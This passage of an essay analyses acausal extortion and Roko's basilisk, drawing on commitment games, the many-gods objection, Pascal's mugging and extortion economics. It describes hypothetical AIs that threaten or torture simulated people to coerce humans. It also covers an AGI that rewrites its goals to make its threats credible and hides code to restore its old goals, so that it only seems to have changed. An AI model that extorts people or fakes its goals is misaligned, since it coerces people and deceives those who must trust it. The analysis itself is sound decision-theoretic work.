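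Critch argues that such norms can get started even if each civilization would support one only if the others did. The argument uses Payor's Lemma, a result in logic. Let x be the statement that everyone supports the norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. The lemma shows that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable too. So if everyone is willing to support the norm as long as they can prove that a proof of everyone's support would make that support real, they will all support it, without having to simulate one another forever.

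The lemma doesn't show that anyone is willing to do this. An AI that expected to gain from extortion might refuse to support a norm against it, whatever the terms.

Other agents could still penalize extortion. In the game with A and B, suppose other civilizations would refuse to trade with A if it threatened anyone. Without a rival, A would stop threatening only if it stood to lose more than 1,000 units of trade. But if B made a counter-threat half the time, A would gain only 450 on average by threatening, so losing slightly more than 450 would be enough to deter it. A norm of refusing to trade with extorters and B's counter-threats might therefore stop A together, even if neither would alone.

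Horosphere found Critch's argument the most reasonable of the usual replies, but worried that the norms might protect only superintelligences, which could agree not to hurt one another and still care no more about people than people care about the microbes they kill with soap. A commenter on Critch's post raised the related problem that a very weak agent would gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, but an agent that knew nobody else was as powerful would have little reason to. The commenter added that even powerful agents can't be sure where they rank, which gives them some reason to be careful.

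Critch doesn't claim that the norms would protect everyone. People often treat each other badly despite having norms against it, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover or obey these norms. His argument is evidence against expecting most powerful agents to be extortionists, but it doesn't rule out that a particular agent would be one.

### A threat against the threatener

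A rival that didn't want to hurt the target could also try to stop A directly. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, studied what happens when agents can make permanent commitments that depend on each other's commitments. They had in mind smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that their creators can't change.

British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. An order to retaliate might deter an enemy who knew about it. But an enemy who could read the letters might already have given orders to attack if they contained such an order. Britain's threat would then cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

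Landis and Schwartzbach also work through a game with three agents, here called Iris, Jack and Kim. Iris moves first and goes left or right. If she goes left, Kim chooses how the game ends, and if she goes right, Jack does. The table shows how each agent ranks the four possible endings, with 1 as the best.

| Ending | Iris | Jack | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris goes left, Kim goes left | 3 | 2 | 3 |
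| Iris goes left, Kim goes right | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Iris goes right, Jack goes left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Iris goes right, Jack goes right | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If nobody can make a binding commitment, Iris goes right and Jack goes left. This is the best outcome for Jack and Kim and the second best for Iris. The outcome would be the same if only one of the three could commit.

But if Iris can commit first and Jack second, she can threaten him. She binds herself to go left unless he has bound himself to go right. He knows that if she goes left, Kim will prefer to go right, which would be his worst ending. So he binds himself to go right, which gives Iris her best ending and Kim her worst.

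Kim is in much the same position as B, because she loses when Jack complies. If she can commit before the other two, she can bind herself to going left if Iris threatens Jack. Jack would then prefer refusing, which gets him his second-best ending, to giving in. Iris would get her third-best, so she does better not to threaten him.

Kim's commitment makes it safer for Jack to refuse and makes Iris's threat backfire, whereas B's counter-threat would punish the target for complying. An AI that would never torture anyone could make a commitment like Kim's if it could protect the target or make A regret the threat.

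However, Kim can't help if she can only commit after Iris and Jack. Once Iris has gone left, Kim would have to give up her second-best ending for her third-best to protect Jack. He can predict that she won't, so he gives in before she has a chance to commit. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that if some agents' commitments have made a successful threat possible, letting one more agent commit after all of them can't remove that possibility.

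With the same rankings, Kim could still protect Jack by committing after Iris, but she would have to do so before he made up his mind. She would know that he was about to give in unless she acted, and going left would be better for her than what would happen if he gave in.

In the acausal case, B must likewise have settled on its policy by the time the target decides, or she must at least be able to predict that B will settle on it. B's anger when it discovers that she helped A isn't enough.

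Landis and Schwartzbach's agents can read one another's commitments and know the order in which they make them. Even so, working out whether commitments could change a game's result is computationally intractable in general, although it is easy for two agents who can see each other's moves. A, B and the target have no contracts to read, so they would have to work out by reasoning alone which of them had committed first.

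## Do the demands of many unknown threateners cancel out?

So far, the target has known which AIs might threaten her. But if she is only reasoning about agents that might exist, she can imagine any number, each with a different demand. One might punish her for failing to help build it, another for helping, and a third for ordering the wrong flavour of ice cream. Many people conclude that these demands cancel out, so she can ignore them all. Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem involving gods.

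### The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is in your interest to believe in God, however unlikely you think it is that he exists. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack, 2012) sets out the usual version in a table like this one, where f is the finite value of a life.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
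| Believe | +∞ | f |
| Don't believe | −∞ or 0 | f |

Believers go to heaven, which has infinite value. Unbelievers get −∞ if there is a hell and 0 if they stop existing. Any chance above zero of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so you should believe. You don't need to know how likely God is, as long as you don't think he is impossible.

In the 18th century, Diderot and Voltaire objected that there is more than one religion to bet on. Later philosophers invented gods who reward people for stepping on every third crack in the pavement or for preferring Chardonnay to all other wines. Pasternack uses a god who admits people to heaven only if they wear purple slippers indoors. If each god turns away the other's followers, the table becomes:

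| | Traditional God exists | Slipper god exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worship the traditional God | +∞ | −∞ or 0 | f |
| Wear purple slippers | −∞ or 0 | +∞ | f |
| Do neither | −∞ or 0 | −∞ or 0 | f |

If there is no hell, worshipping either god has infinite expected value. You still do better by choosing one than by choosing neither, but you have no way to decide which. Other philosophers have imagined a god who rewards only people who reject religion, which would give unbelief infinite expected value too.

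The options tie here because a one in a billion chance of an infinite reward is worth as much as a 90% chance, not because anything cancels out. If there is a hell, worshipping either god means adding +∞ to −∞, which is undefined. Punishments by an AI are usually assumed to be finite, so their probabilities matter and one demand can outweigh another. Someone who thinks the threats cancel out therefore has to show that they are equal.

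### Can some of the gods be ruled out?

The philosopher Jeff Jordan defends the wager by ignoring invented gods. He argues that generations of people have examined the traditional religions, but nobody has examined the slipper god. Pasternack replies that this won't persuade unbelievers, the people the wager is supposed to convince. Earlier generations also knew much less than we do, and traditionally blamed demons for disease. By Jordan's standard, the first Christians and the first Muslims should have rejected their own religions because they were new.

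Pasternack tries to rule out gods using only what a person must already assume to make the wager. The table lists his four requirements, each with a comparable threatener where one exists.

| Requirement | A god that fails it | A comparable threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The same choice always has the same result | A trickster who rewards people on a whim | An AI that punishes people at random |
| Different choices have different results | A god who saves everyone, or damns everyone | An AI that tortures everyone, whatever they did |
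| You can trust your own reasoning | A deceiver who makes you get your sums wrong | A simulator that tampers with your thoughts |
| The universe is just | A god who damns good people for wearing the wrong slippers | None |

The last requirement comes from Kant, who thought that practical reasoning presupposes a world in which people are ultimately as happy as they deserve to be. Even if Kant was right, this wouldn't rule out an unjust AI, since an AI could torture people without controlling their ultimate fate. An AI might also have a practical reason for a petty demand, since your choice of ice cream could, through a long chain of accidents, affect which AI people build.

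The first two requirements help the target by excluding AIs that punish people at random or punish everyone, since these give her no reason to prefer one choice to another. But none of the four requirements rules out a rival that reliably punishes people for complying with somebody else. Pasternack claims only to have made it harder to defeat the wager by inventing another god, not to have completely answered the many-gods objection.

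### Balanced, unknown or too small to matter?

LessWrong users have often raised the many-gods objection to Roko's basilisk. In Horosphere's discussion, one user imagined an AI that would torture people for wasting their time on the subject, and another AI that would reward them for it with unlimited free ice cream. Someone else pointed out that nobody could obey every possible threatener at once.

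Remarks like these can support three different claims:

- Symmetry: every demand has an equally likely opposite, so the threats balance.
- Ignorance: the threats may favour one choice over another, but we can't tell which.
- Dilution: there are so many possible threateners that each one is too unlikely to matter.

Symmetry is the hardest to establish. As with a single rival, it depends on both the chance and the severity of each punishment, so it isn't enough for every threatener to have an opposite somewhere. Some philosophers think that every possible world is real, which would mean that somebody somewhere makes every possible demand. Even then, far more people in the target's position might be punished for refusing than for complying.

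The threats could balance without pairing off exactly. If one AI's threat carried an expected loss of 20 units for her, 40 opposing threats with an expected loss of half a unit each would offset it. But she would need some reason to expect the totals to match. She might have one if future AIs were a random sample of all possible minds, and those minds as a whole favoured neither choice. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion objected that people build AIs to do useful work, which almost no possible mind could do, so the AIs they might build come from a tiny and very unrepresentative part of that range.

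A claim of ignorance is much easier to defend, because the target only has to admit that she knows very little. But if she doesn't know whether the threats balance, she can't conclude that they do. Suppose she can either help to build a particular AI or refuse. Of four possible threateners, W and X would punish her for refusing, while Y and Z would punish her for helping. The table gives invented figures for her average loss from each threat.

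| Threatener | Loss if she helps (known) | Loss if she refuses (known) | Loss if she helps (uncertain) | Loss if she refuses (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 to 35 |
| X | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| Y | 20 | 0 | 5 to 35 | 0 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 0 to 20 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 5 to 55 | 5 to 55 |

If she knows the figures, the threats balance exactly, and she should refuse if helping has any other downside. If she is uncertain, helping might leave her as much as 50 units better or worse off.

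She could use the middle of each range as her best guess. The totals would again be 30 and 30, so she would still refuse, but very little evidence would be enough to change her mind. If she learned that she would lose at least 15 units from W's threat, the middle of its range would rise from 20 to 25. She should then help if she would lose less than 5 units by helping. The same discovery about Y would give her another reason to refuse.

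She would also benefit from finding out more. Suppose she gives up 1 unit by helping, and she thinks helping is equally likely to save her 50 units or lose her another 50. If someone could tell her which, she would help half the time and gain 49 units each time, so the information would be worth 24.5 units on average. If she already knew that the threats balanced, the information would be worth nothing.

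She may not have a good reason to use the middle of each range. If she won't settle on a best guess, she can't decide by comparing her average losses and needs some other basis.

Dilution requires the threateners to want different things, but the threats don't have to balance. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some AI will punish the target for ignoring its demand, and that she would lose 1,000 units if punished. If she ignores every demand, she loses 10 units on average. If there are N equally likely demands and she can obey only one, obeying it reduces her average loss by 10/N units. If she loses 1 unit by obeying, then obeying isn't worthwhile when there are more than ten demands. With a million demands, obeying one reduces her average loss by only 0.00001 units.

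But if 60% of the AIs that would punish her wanted the same thing, she would save 6 units by doing it, however many there were. Dilution is a good reason to ignore a demand to wear purple slippers, but a weaker one when many AIs might share the demand, such as a demand to give money to speed up AI development.

One commenter told Horosphere that, with 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities on each side, the expected gain from an acausal trade would be too small to justify even a tiny amount of thought. Horosphere objected that this seemed to treat every possible trade as equally likely. The objection is fair, because a few possibilities could be much more likely than the rest, however many there are.

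### Why Interstice and Horosphere talked past each other

Interstice's argument relied mainly on people's ignorance about the possible threateners. Horosphere later wrote in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* that Interstice thought there would be so many competing AIs that nobody could make a well-informed decision to obey one of them. Interstice also argued that it would be pointless to threaten people who had no idea what the threatener wanted.

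Horosphere agreed that we can't be confident about what future extorters would want, but denied that "the probabilities all cancel out."

That objection is to symmetry, which Interstice's argument about pointless threats doesn't depend on. A threatener gains nothing if its target can't work out what it wants, even if its threat is more likely than any other. But Horosphere doesn't need to be confident about the demand. If a rough guess makes the target even slightly more likely to comply, the threat might be worthwhile for an AI that can punish people using very few resources.

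Their disagreement therefore comes down to whether we know anything at all about what a future AI would demand. Horosphere thought we did.

### Wouldn't a future AI want to exist?

Horosphere's main reason was that a future AI would probably want to exist. A god who punishes believers seems about as likely as one who punishes unbelievers, but an AI that would rather not exist seems much less likely than one that wants to. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the basilisk would be limited to far fewer possible worlds than Pascal's imaginary beings, because people might build it on this planet within a few decades.

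This is a good objection to treating all demands as equally likely, but it is less useful for deciding what to do, because helping one AI to exist can make another less likely to exist. Their shared desire to exist gives her a reason to comply only if she can do something that helps most of them.

One commenter thought that AIs that would rather not exist might be outnumbered but have much stronger preferences. If 99 out of 100 threateners were glad to exist and the other one hated it, that one could balance the rest by punishing its creators 99 times as severely. Nobody has any evidence that it would, but the target can't compare the threats just by counting the AIs on each side.

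Horosphere also thought that an AI with exactly opposite aims would be less likely than the original, because its goal would probably be more complicated. But a rival only has to lose something when people comply, as the AI that needed the same matter for its factories did.

### Is the best-known threat a focal point?

Even if there are many possible demands, one might stand out. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't agree on a place beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. It had no special advantage as a meeting place, but each person expected the other to think of it. Game theorists call an obvious choice like this a focal point, or a Schelling point.

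Horosphere suggested that the original basilisk might be a focal point for threats. Many people have heard of it, so an AI that wanted to influence people in the past might choose the demand they were most likely to think of.

Interstice replied that we have almost no idea what would be focal for superintelligences. The people Schelling asked lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from New Haven arrived at Grand Central. People from elsewhere might have chosen differently. An AI with a vastly different history might not find our best-known thought experiment obvious.

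Interstice also argued that how well known a scenario is would have very little effect on which AI people build. Horosphere agreed, but thought it could still affect what that AI chose to do. This limited point seems right, because the AI is trying to influence humans as well as coordinate with other superintelligences. It therefore has a reason to care about what humans find obvious, even if the demand would never have occurred to it otherwise.

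But the same publicity makes the opposite demand easier to think of. Anyone who has heard that an AI might punish people for not helping it can imagine another AI punishing them for giving in. The second demand is less famous, but it is still far more obvious than an arbitrary one, such as a demand to wear purple slippers. A focal point therefore narrows the range of threats but leaves more than one.

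People who have heard of the basilisk have often also heard that most others reject it. An AI looking for the most common response to the threat might conclude that people refuse to comply.

### Could the target be punished whatever she does?

Even if the threats balance exactly, they might still be bad for the target. In the table of four threateners, she loses 30 units on average whether she helps or refuses. Obeying therefore doesn't reduce the harm she can expect, but she would be better off if nobody had threatened her.

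The LessWrong question *Is acausal extortion possible?* raises this problem. Suppose one alien would punish you for ordering vanilla ice cream and another would punish you for ordering chocolate. You may as well order whichever you prefer, but you will be punished either way. The worry in the post was that simply understanding acausal extortion, rather than disobeying a particular alien, would make someone a target, because a threatener has no reason to threaten a person who has never thought of it.

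The many-gods objection and Pasternack's second requirement don't address this, because both are about which demand to obey. A god who damns everyone gives you no reason to prefer one religion to another, but you would still have good reason to hope he doesn't exist.

A commenter replied that it made no sense to call this blackmail if the target didn't know what the blackmailer wanted. Why would an alien make copies of someone who had realised there were many rival aliens and started ignoring them all? If each alien can predict that she will order the ice cream she likes, none of them gains anything by punishing her. Both threats should then disappear, and her expected loss should fall from 30 units to zero.

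That answer works if the aliens predict her individually. It may fail, as it may with a lone threatener, if the aliens use one policy for everyone who understands acausal extortion and enough of the other people would obey.

The questioner also suggested that someone could divide her efforts among several possible agents, according to how likely each one is to exist. That may work for trades, since she can do a small favour for each partner, but it works less well for threats. She can't both help to build an AI and prevent it from existing, and a threatener that demands all her spare money may still punish her for giving only a tenth of it.

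### How is this different from Pascal's mugging?

Some people dismiss the basilisk as a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named in 2007. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising his offer, pointing out that however unlikely he is to keep his word, some reward would make the bet worthwhile. Pascal hands over the wallet when the mugger offers a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life.

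In one of Yudkowsky's versions, the mugger asks for five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill unimaginably many people if he doesn't get it. Unlike Pascal's wager, neither version needs an infinite reward or punishment. Anyone who accepted the reasoning could be robbed repeatedly.

The main dispute is how quickly a promise or threat becomes less likely as the stakes rise. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the mugger will inflict 1,000 units of harm. The table shows the average loss from refusing him as his threats grow, under three assumptions about how the chance falls.

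| Harm threatened | Chance falls with the square root of the harm | Chance falls in proportion to the harm | Chance falls with the square of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

If paying costs 0.01 units, the mugger succeeds under the first assumption by threatening more than 100,000 units of harm. Under the other two, he gains nothing by making his threat worse.

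The economist Robin Hanson suggested why the chance might fall quickly. It would be extremely unusual for one person to be able to affect a vast number of others who couldn't affect him in the same way, so we should start out thinking this is very unlikely. Yudkowsky pointed out that this might stop someone from believing he could help that many people even if he had overwhelming evidence. Another solution is to put a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be.

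Pascal could also use the many-gods objection, since the mugger might be a malicious being who tortures people for paying him. But the mugger's promise is at least slight evidence that paying would be rewarded, and when the stakes are enormous, slight evidence may be enough to favor paying. The target of an acausal threat receives no promise, so any evidence that one demand is more likely than another has to come from what she knows about AI.

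Horosphere didn't think the basilisk was a Pascal's mugging, because the chances involved weren't tiny. Horosphere estimated that responding to the basilisk would almost certainly change the chance of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000. Another commenter's best guess was closer to one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. If the punishment were a loss of 1,000 units, then by Horosphere's estimate, complying would be worth at least 1 unit on average, and people ordinarily take that kind of risk seriously. By the other commenter's estimate, the loss would have to be 10 billion units for complying to be worth as much.

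Someone could always imagine a punishment bad enough to outweigh everything else, but a commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replied that it must also be likely enough. Worse punishments may be less likely, because simulating someone's torture for a million years would take roughly a million times as much computing as simulating it for one year, giving the AI a much stronger reason to bluff. But this doesn't show whether the chance would fall faster than the harm grows, and an AI might be able to make the torture more intense without using many more resources.

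## Does a refusal policy hold when threateners can be replaced?

Refusing can protect a target from a lone threatener that predicts her well, because it would gain nothing by threatening her. But another threatener might take its place and make the same demand, as Alice's brother did when he took over her button. A threatener might also make itself want to punish people who refuse, so that it would no longer back down just to save resources.

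### A hundred chances to misjudge a refuser

Suppose there are 100 potential threateners who would threaten only people they expect to pay, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular refuser for a payer. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them threatens the refuser is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So there is about a 63% chance that at least one does.

Whether she should pay instead depends on how much harm they could do in total. Suppose she loses $1,000,000 by refusing a threat, as in mechanical blackmail. If all 100 can tell that she pays, always paying costs her $100,000. The table shows her average loss if she always refuses.

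| Chance that each threatener misjudges a refuser | Chance that at least one threatens her | Average loss if they can ruin her only once | Average loss if each can do fresh harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | $634,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If each threatener can do new harm, refusing is cheaper than paying when each makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000. This is the same limit as for a single blackmailer, because extra threateners increase a payer's total payments and a refuser's expected loss in the same proportion. If they can ruin the target only once, extra threateners favour refusal, because a refuser can't lose more than $1,000,000 while a payer must pay each one. With 1,000 threateners, refusing is slightly cheaper even if each is wrong 1% of the time.

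The threateners' mistakes may not be independent. If all 100 rely on the same old diary, one misleading entry could lead them all to the same mistake. There would then be a 1% chance that they all threaten her and a 99% chance that none does. If they can ruin her only once, her average loss from refusing falls from $634,000 to $10,000, which is much less than paying would cost. Acausal threateners might well share mistakes like this, because they would have to model the same person from the same records.

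But the threateners might all want the same act, such as a donation to speed up AI development. One donation would then satisfy all of them, so complying would cost $1,000 in total instead of $100,000. If their mistakes were independent, refusing would be cheaper only if each made fewer than about one mistake in 100,000. Successors are therefore most dangerous to a refuser when one act of compliance would satisfy them all.

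### Why one payment leads to another

When each threatener wants its own payment, paying Alice doesn't stop her brother from making his own threat, and it may attract strangers. Suppose each payment Bob makes attracts half a new threat on average, with the same demand of $1,000. If he pays every time, he makes two payments on average, including Alice's (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), so giving in to her costs him $2,000. If each payment attracts 0.9 new threats, he makes ten payments on average and loses $10,000, as much as he would lose if Alice pressed her button. If each attracts one or more, his expected loss has no limit.

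Economists have studied similar problems in organised crime. In *Extortion*, Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) modelled gangs that demand money from shops, and found that gangs may destroy property even in equilibrium. In a discussion-paper version, they added that the potential profits can lead to wasteful competition among gangs. Making extortion less profitable doesn't always make it less common, since they also found that gangs may respond to better police protection by extorting more to make up for lost tribute.

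Victims don't necessarily benefit when extortion gangs stop competing. In 2016, gangs in El Salvador agreed not to attack each other. In *Market Structure and Extortion*, Brown, Montero and colleagues found that the agreement greatly reduced violence but increased the amount people paid. Similarly, a target who hoped that one threatener would keep the others away might find that it demanded more.

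Whether extortion occurs can also depend on the number of potential victims. *Credible threats in extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1997) models a gang that has to invest before it makes any threats, while its victims are unsure what it has invested. The only equilibrium has no extortion when there are few potential victims, but with many, that equilibrium disappears and every remaining one involves extortion and some expected violence.

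Suppose a gang must spend $10,000 to equip itself to punish people, and each shop would pay $1,000 to avoid punishment. With five shops, the gang could collect at most $5,000 and would lose money, so the shopkeepers can safely assume that it isn't equipped. With 50 shops, it could collect $50,000, so they can't be so sure.

An AI that applied one policy to everyone who had considered its threat might likewise punish someone for refusing, even if it would not have punished her had it decided her case separately.

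### What if other people pay?

A threatener that deals with many people may punish one of them to influence the rest. In a model by Dal Bó, a corrupt judge builds a reputation by giving unduly harsh sentences to defendants who don't bribe her. Armstrong describes a similar problem in *Blackmail, continued*. He says American prosecutors threaten people with enormous sentences to get them to accept a lesser charge without a trial. To keep the threat believable, prosecutors occasionally have to put someone who rejects the offer on trial and punish them severely. Announcing that you will always reject such offers doesn't protect you, because you may be the one they make an example of.

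If everyone refused, prosecutors would have no reason to make these threats. But most people aren't updateless agents, and nobody can read everyone else's mind. Armstrong concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in to blackmail.

His commenters considered a group of 10 refusers and 1,000 payers. Someone with the same gains and costs as Alice who threatened all of them would collect $1,000,000 and spend $5,000 punishing the refusers. As before, the threatener profits if more than a third of the people he threatens would pay.

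One commenter thought refusers would be safe, however few they were, if they could prove they would refuse. Another replied that the threatener would also have to convince the payers that he could tell them apart from refusers. Otherwise the payers would see refusers go unpunished and start refusing too. Sparing the ten refusers saves him $5,000, but he loses $1,000 for every payer who copies them. If more than five of the 1,000 payers would copy them, he does better to punish all ten, even though he knows it won't change their minds.

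Another commenter thought prosecutors might threaten everyone and punish those who refused, whatever they had signaled. The reply was that prosecutors do this because it works, so they might stop if enough people refused. Someone else cited estimates that more than 90% of cases end in plea bargains, which means the courts couldn't cope if most defendants insisted on a trial.

If a threatener can punish only a limited number of people, a mass refusal could work sooner than his profits suggest. Suppose he can punish only 50 people and 500 refuse. Each then has a 10% chance of being punished. If punishment costs a person $10,000, refusing costs each of them $1,000 on average, no more than paying would. An AI with enough computing power might not have such a limit.

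A group may also be harder to extort if the punishment falls on everyone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that someone who gives in may still suffer because others didn't. Suppose the threatener will punish all ten members of a group unless all ten pay, and each is 90% likely to pay. The chance that the other nine pay is only 39%, so a member who pays will usually be punished anyway. She also has a reason to let the others pay and hope that their payments satisfy him.

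### Threateners that make themselves want to punish

An AI might rewrite its own goals to make its threats credible. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss when an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do this. The orthogonality thesis is the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An AGI would normally want to keep its goals, since one that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them. Miller and colleagues think it would usually change them only under these conditions:

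- It expects the change to serve its old goals.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can see at least part of what its goals are.

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could make its threats credible by visibly giving itself a strong dislike of breaking its word.

A threatener's dislike of breaking its word would affect refusers differently from a desire to punish them. Suppose Alice can take one of two pills. One makes breaking her word feel as bad as losing $600, and the other makes ruining someone who has refused her feel as good as gaining $600. Pressing her button still costs her $500.

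| Alice's pill | She threatens a payer | She threatens a refuser | She leaves a refuser alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hates breaking her word | +1,000 | −500 | 0 |
| Enjoys ruining refusers | +1,000 | +100 | 0 |

Whichever pill she takes, she will press the button if she threatens Bob and he refuses. But if she only hates breaking her word, she won't threaten someone she expects to refuse, so Bob's refusal policy still protects him. If she enjoys ruining refusers, she will threaten him anyway.

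His policy might still have discouraged her from taking the second pill. Before taking it, she cares only about money and can foresee that she will waste $500 on every refuser she meets. But if she expects most of the people she meets to pay, she may take it anyway.

Miller and colleagues note that the AGI would do better still if it only seemed to have changed. It could hide, near its code, a computer virus that would later restore its old goals. Other agents would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, but nobody can examine the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

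An AGI could also defend itself by publicly making itself strongly dislike giving in to blackmail, much like the pride Schwarz suggested, but it would first have to define blackmail. Miller and colleagues ask how to distinguish someone who won't accept less than $80 out of $100 from someone who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95.

### Would the harm have happened without the threat?

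In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), the law professor Elhauge proposes a test that might help. Under this test, a threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened if threats had been impossible. If the act would have happened anyway, like the dam that the farmer needed for his own fields, announcing it is a warning.

The distinction between warnings and threats matters because preventing a warning can hurt both sides. Suppose a supplier can't afford to deliver at the agreed price and will stop unless the buyer pays more. If the supplier can't tell the buyer this, the deliveries still stop. But if the supplier could easily deliver and threatens to stop only to get more money, the deliveries continue when the threat is prevented. Elhauge thinks courts should refuse to enforce contract changes that result from contrived threats, which would remove the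 profit from making them. The target of an acausal threat has no court to help her, so she can remove the profit only by refusing.

A threatener may actually carry out a contrived threat. Elhauge's example is a loan shark who becomes disposed to severely punish people who don't pay. That disposition may lead him to kill someone even when he hides the killing too well for it to help his reputation.

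If a threatener has changed itself, the result depends on whether we apply the test to the changed threatener or to its decision to change. Suppose Alice takes a different pill, which makes her hate Bob so much that she would press the button even if she couldn't ask him for anything. Only $1,000 would calm her down. Her demand is a warning if we look only at Alice after the pill, but a contrived threat if we include her decision to take it, because she took it only to get Bob's money.

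Elhauge counts a threat as contrived if the threatener made an earlier commitment only to support it, however certain they are to carry it out. Elhauge contrasts this with a definition of Schelling's, which considers what the threatener would have wanted to do just before making the threat. By that definition, Alice's demand would be a warning.

It makes sense to consider the earlier decision when choosing a refusal policy. Bob's policy can only deter choices that somebody makes with his response in mind. Refusing won't stop Alice if she has always hated him, so he does better to pay. But if she is still deciding whether to take the pill, his refusal gives her a reason not to.

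Bob may not be able to tell which kind of enemy he is facing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that he will meet a natural enemy, someone who has always hated him, and a 60% chance that someone would take the pill if he were known to pay. Always paying then costs him $650 on average. If he always refuses and nobody takes the pill, he loses $500 on average. Refusing is cheaper as long as paying would attract more than nine pill-takers for every natural enemy.

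The same question arises for an AI that punishes people who didn't help build it. If it became vengeful because of an accident in its training, nobody could have prevented the punishment by refusing to give in. But if its designers made it vengeful to frighten people into donating, the threat would be contrived even if the AI sincerely wanted revenge, and a settled policy of refusal might have deterred the designers.

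### How a commitment race works

Bob would like to commit to refusing before Alice commits to punishing him, and she would like to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what can happen when both sides hurry. The argument is about agents that consider only the expected consequences of their options and don't care whether someone's past malice created those options. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would damage their reputations too much.

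The race develops in these steps:

1. Each agent learns about the other while deciding what to commit itself to.
2. If an agent learns that the other has already made a commitment, it adapts, even if that means accepting a bad deal.
3. Each would therefore rather commit before it learns anything that would make it give in, and leave the other to adapt.
4. Both may then commit without knowing what the other has done.
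5. If their commitments conflict, neither can back down.

In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who throws out his steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver sees him do it. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

*The Commitment Races problem* stresses that an agent can come first without committing earlier in clock time. Each agent learns about the others on its own timeline and gives in to the commitments it has learned about so far. Suppose someone decides in 2030 how to respond to an AI that will choose its policy in 2050. If she complies because she works out that it will punish refusal whatever she does, the AI has come first. If it chooses its policy only after predicting that she will refuse, she has come first.

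The table shows the possible results for Alice and Bob, assuming that each then keeps to their commitment.

| What they learn before committing | What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice learns that Bob will refuse | She makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
| Bob learns that Alice will punish refusal | He pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Neither learns about the other | He refuses and she presses the button | −$500 | −$10,000 |

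Every successor starts a new race, and Bob's refusal doesn't protect him from one that has already bound itself to punish refusers.

Agents that only want to defend themselves can also end up fighting. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

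Both solutions are respectable definitions of a fair deal, but they can differ substantially. Suppose A and B are dividing $100 and get nothing if they can't agree, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, in this case two thirds, so A gets about $66.67 and B gets about $33.33. If each insists on the solution that favours it, their demands total about $116.67, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

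Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could be this reckless. They would all benefit from thinking for longer, but each has its own reason to commit earlier, when it knows less. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to do it, but an AGI might be able to bind itself to a threat by changing its code.

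Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, which might be a reason for optimism. Kokotajlo thinks they could be more common among AGIs, since some might be harder to retaliate against than people, and reputation might restrain them less. But Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem and describes these claims as "weakly held."

### Could careful agents avoid a disaster?

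A LessWrong post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) wouldn't need to rush to make commitments. An agent could think for as long as it liked about what to commit to, provided it didn't simulate the other agent first. If it couldn't see the other agent's threats until it had committed, those threats couldn't influence its commitment.

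The agents might still make incompatible commitments, so the post suggests punishments in proportion to the size of the conflict. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so only 6% of the pie is lost. The table applies the same rule to larger demands.

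| Each commits to taking | Each ends up with | Pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

The rule works well only if the agents guess each other's demands quite accurately. The post's author expects superintelligences to do so. The extra punishment is meant to discourage greedy demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in case the other asked for only 30%, and would still get 49% if the other asked for more.

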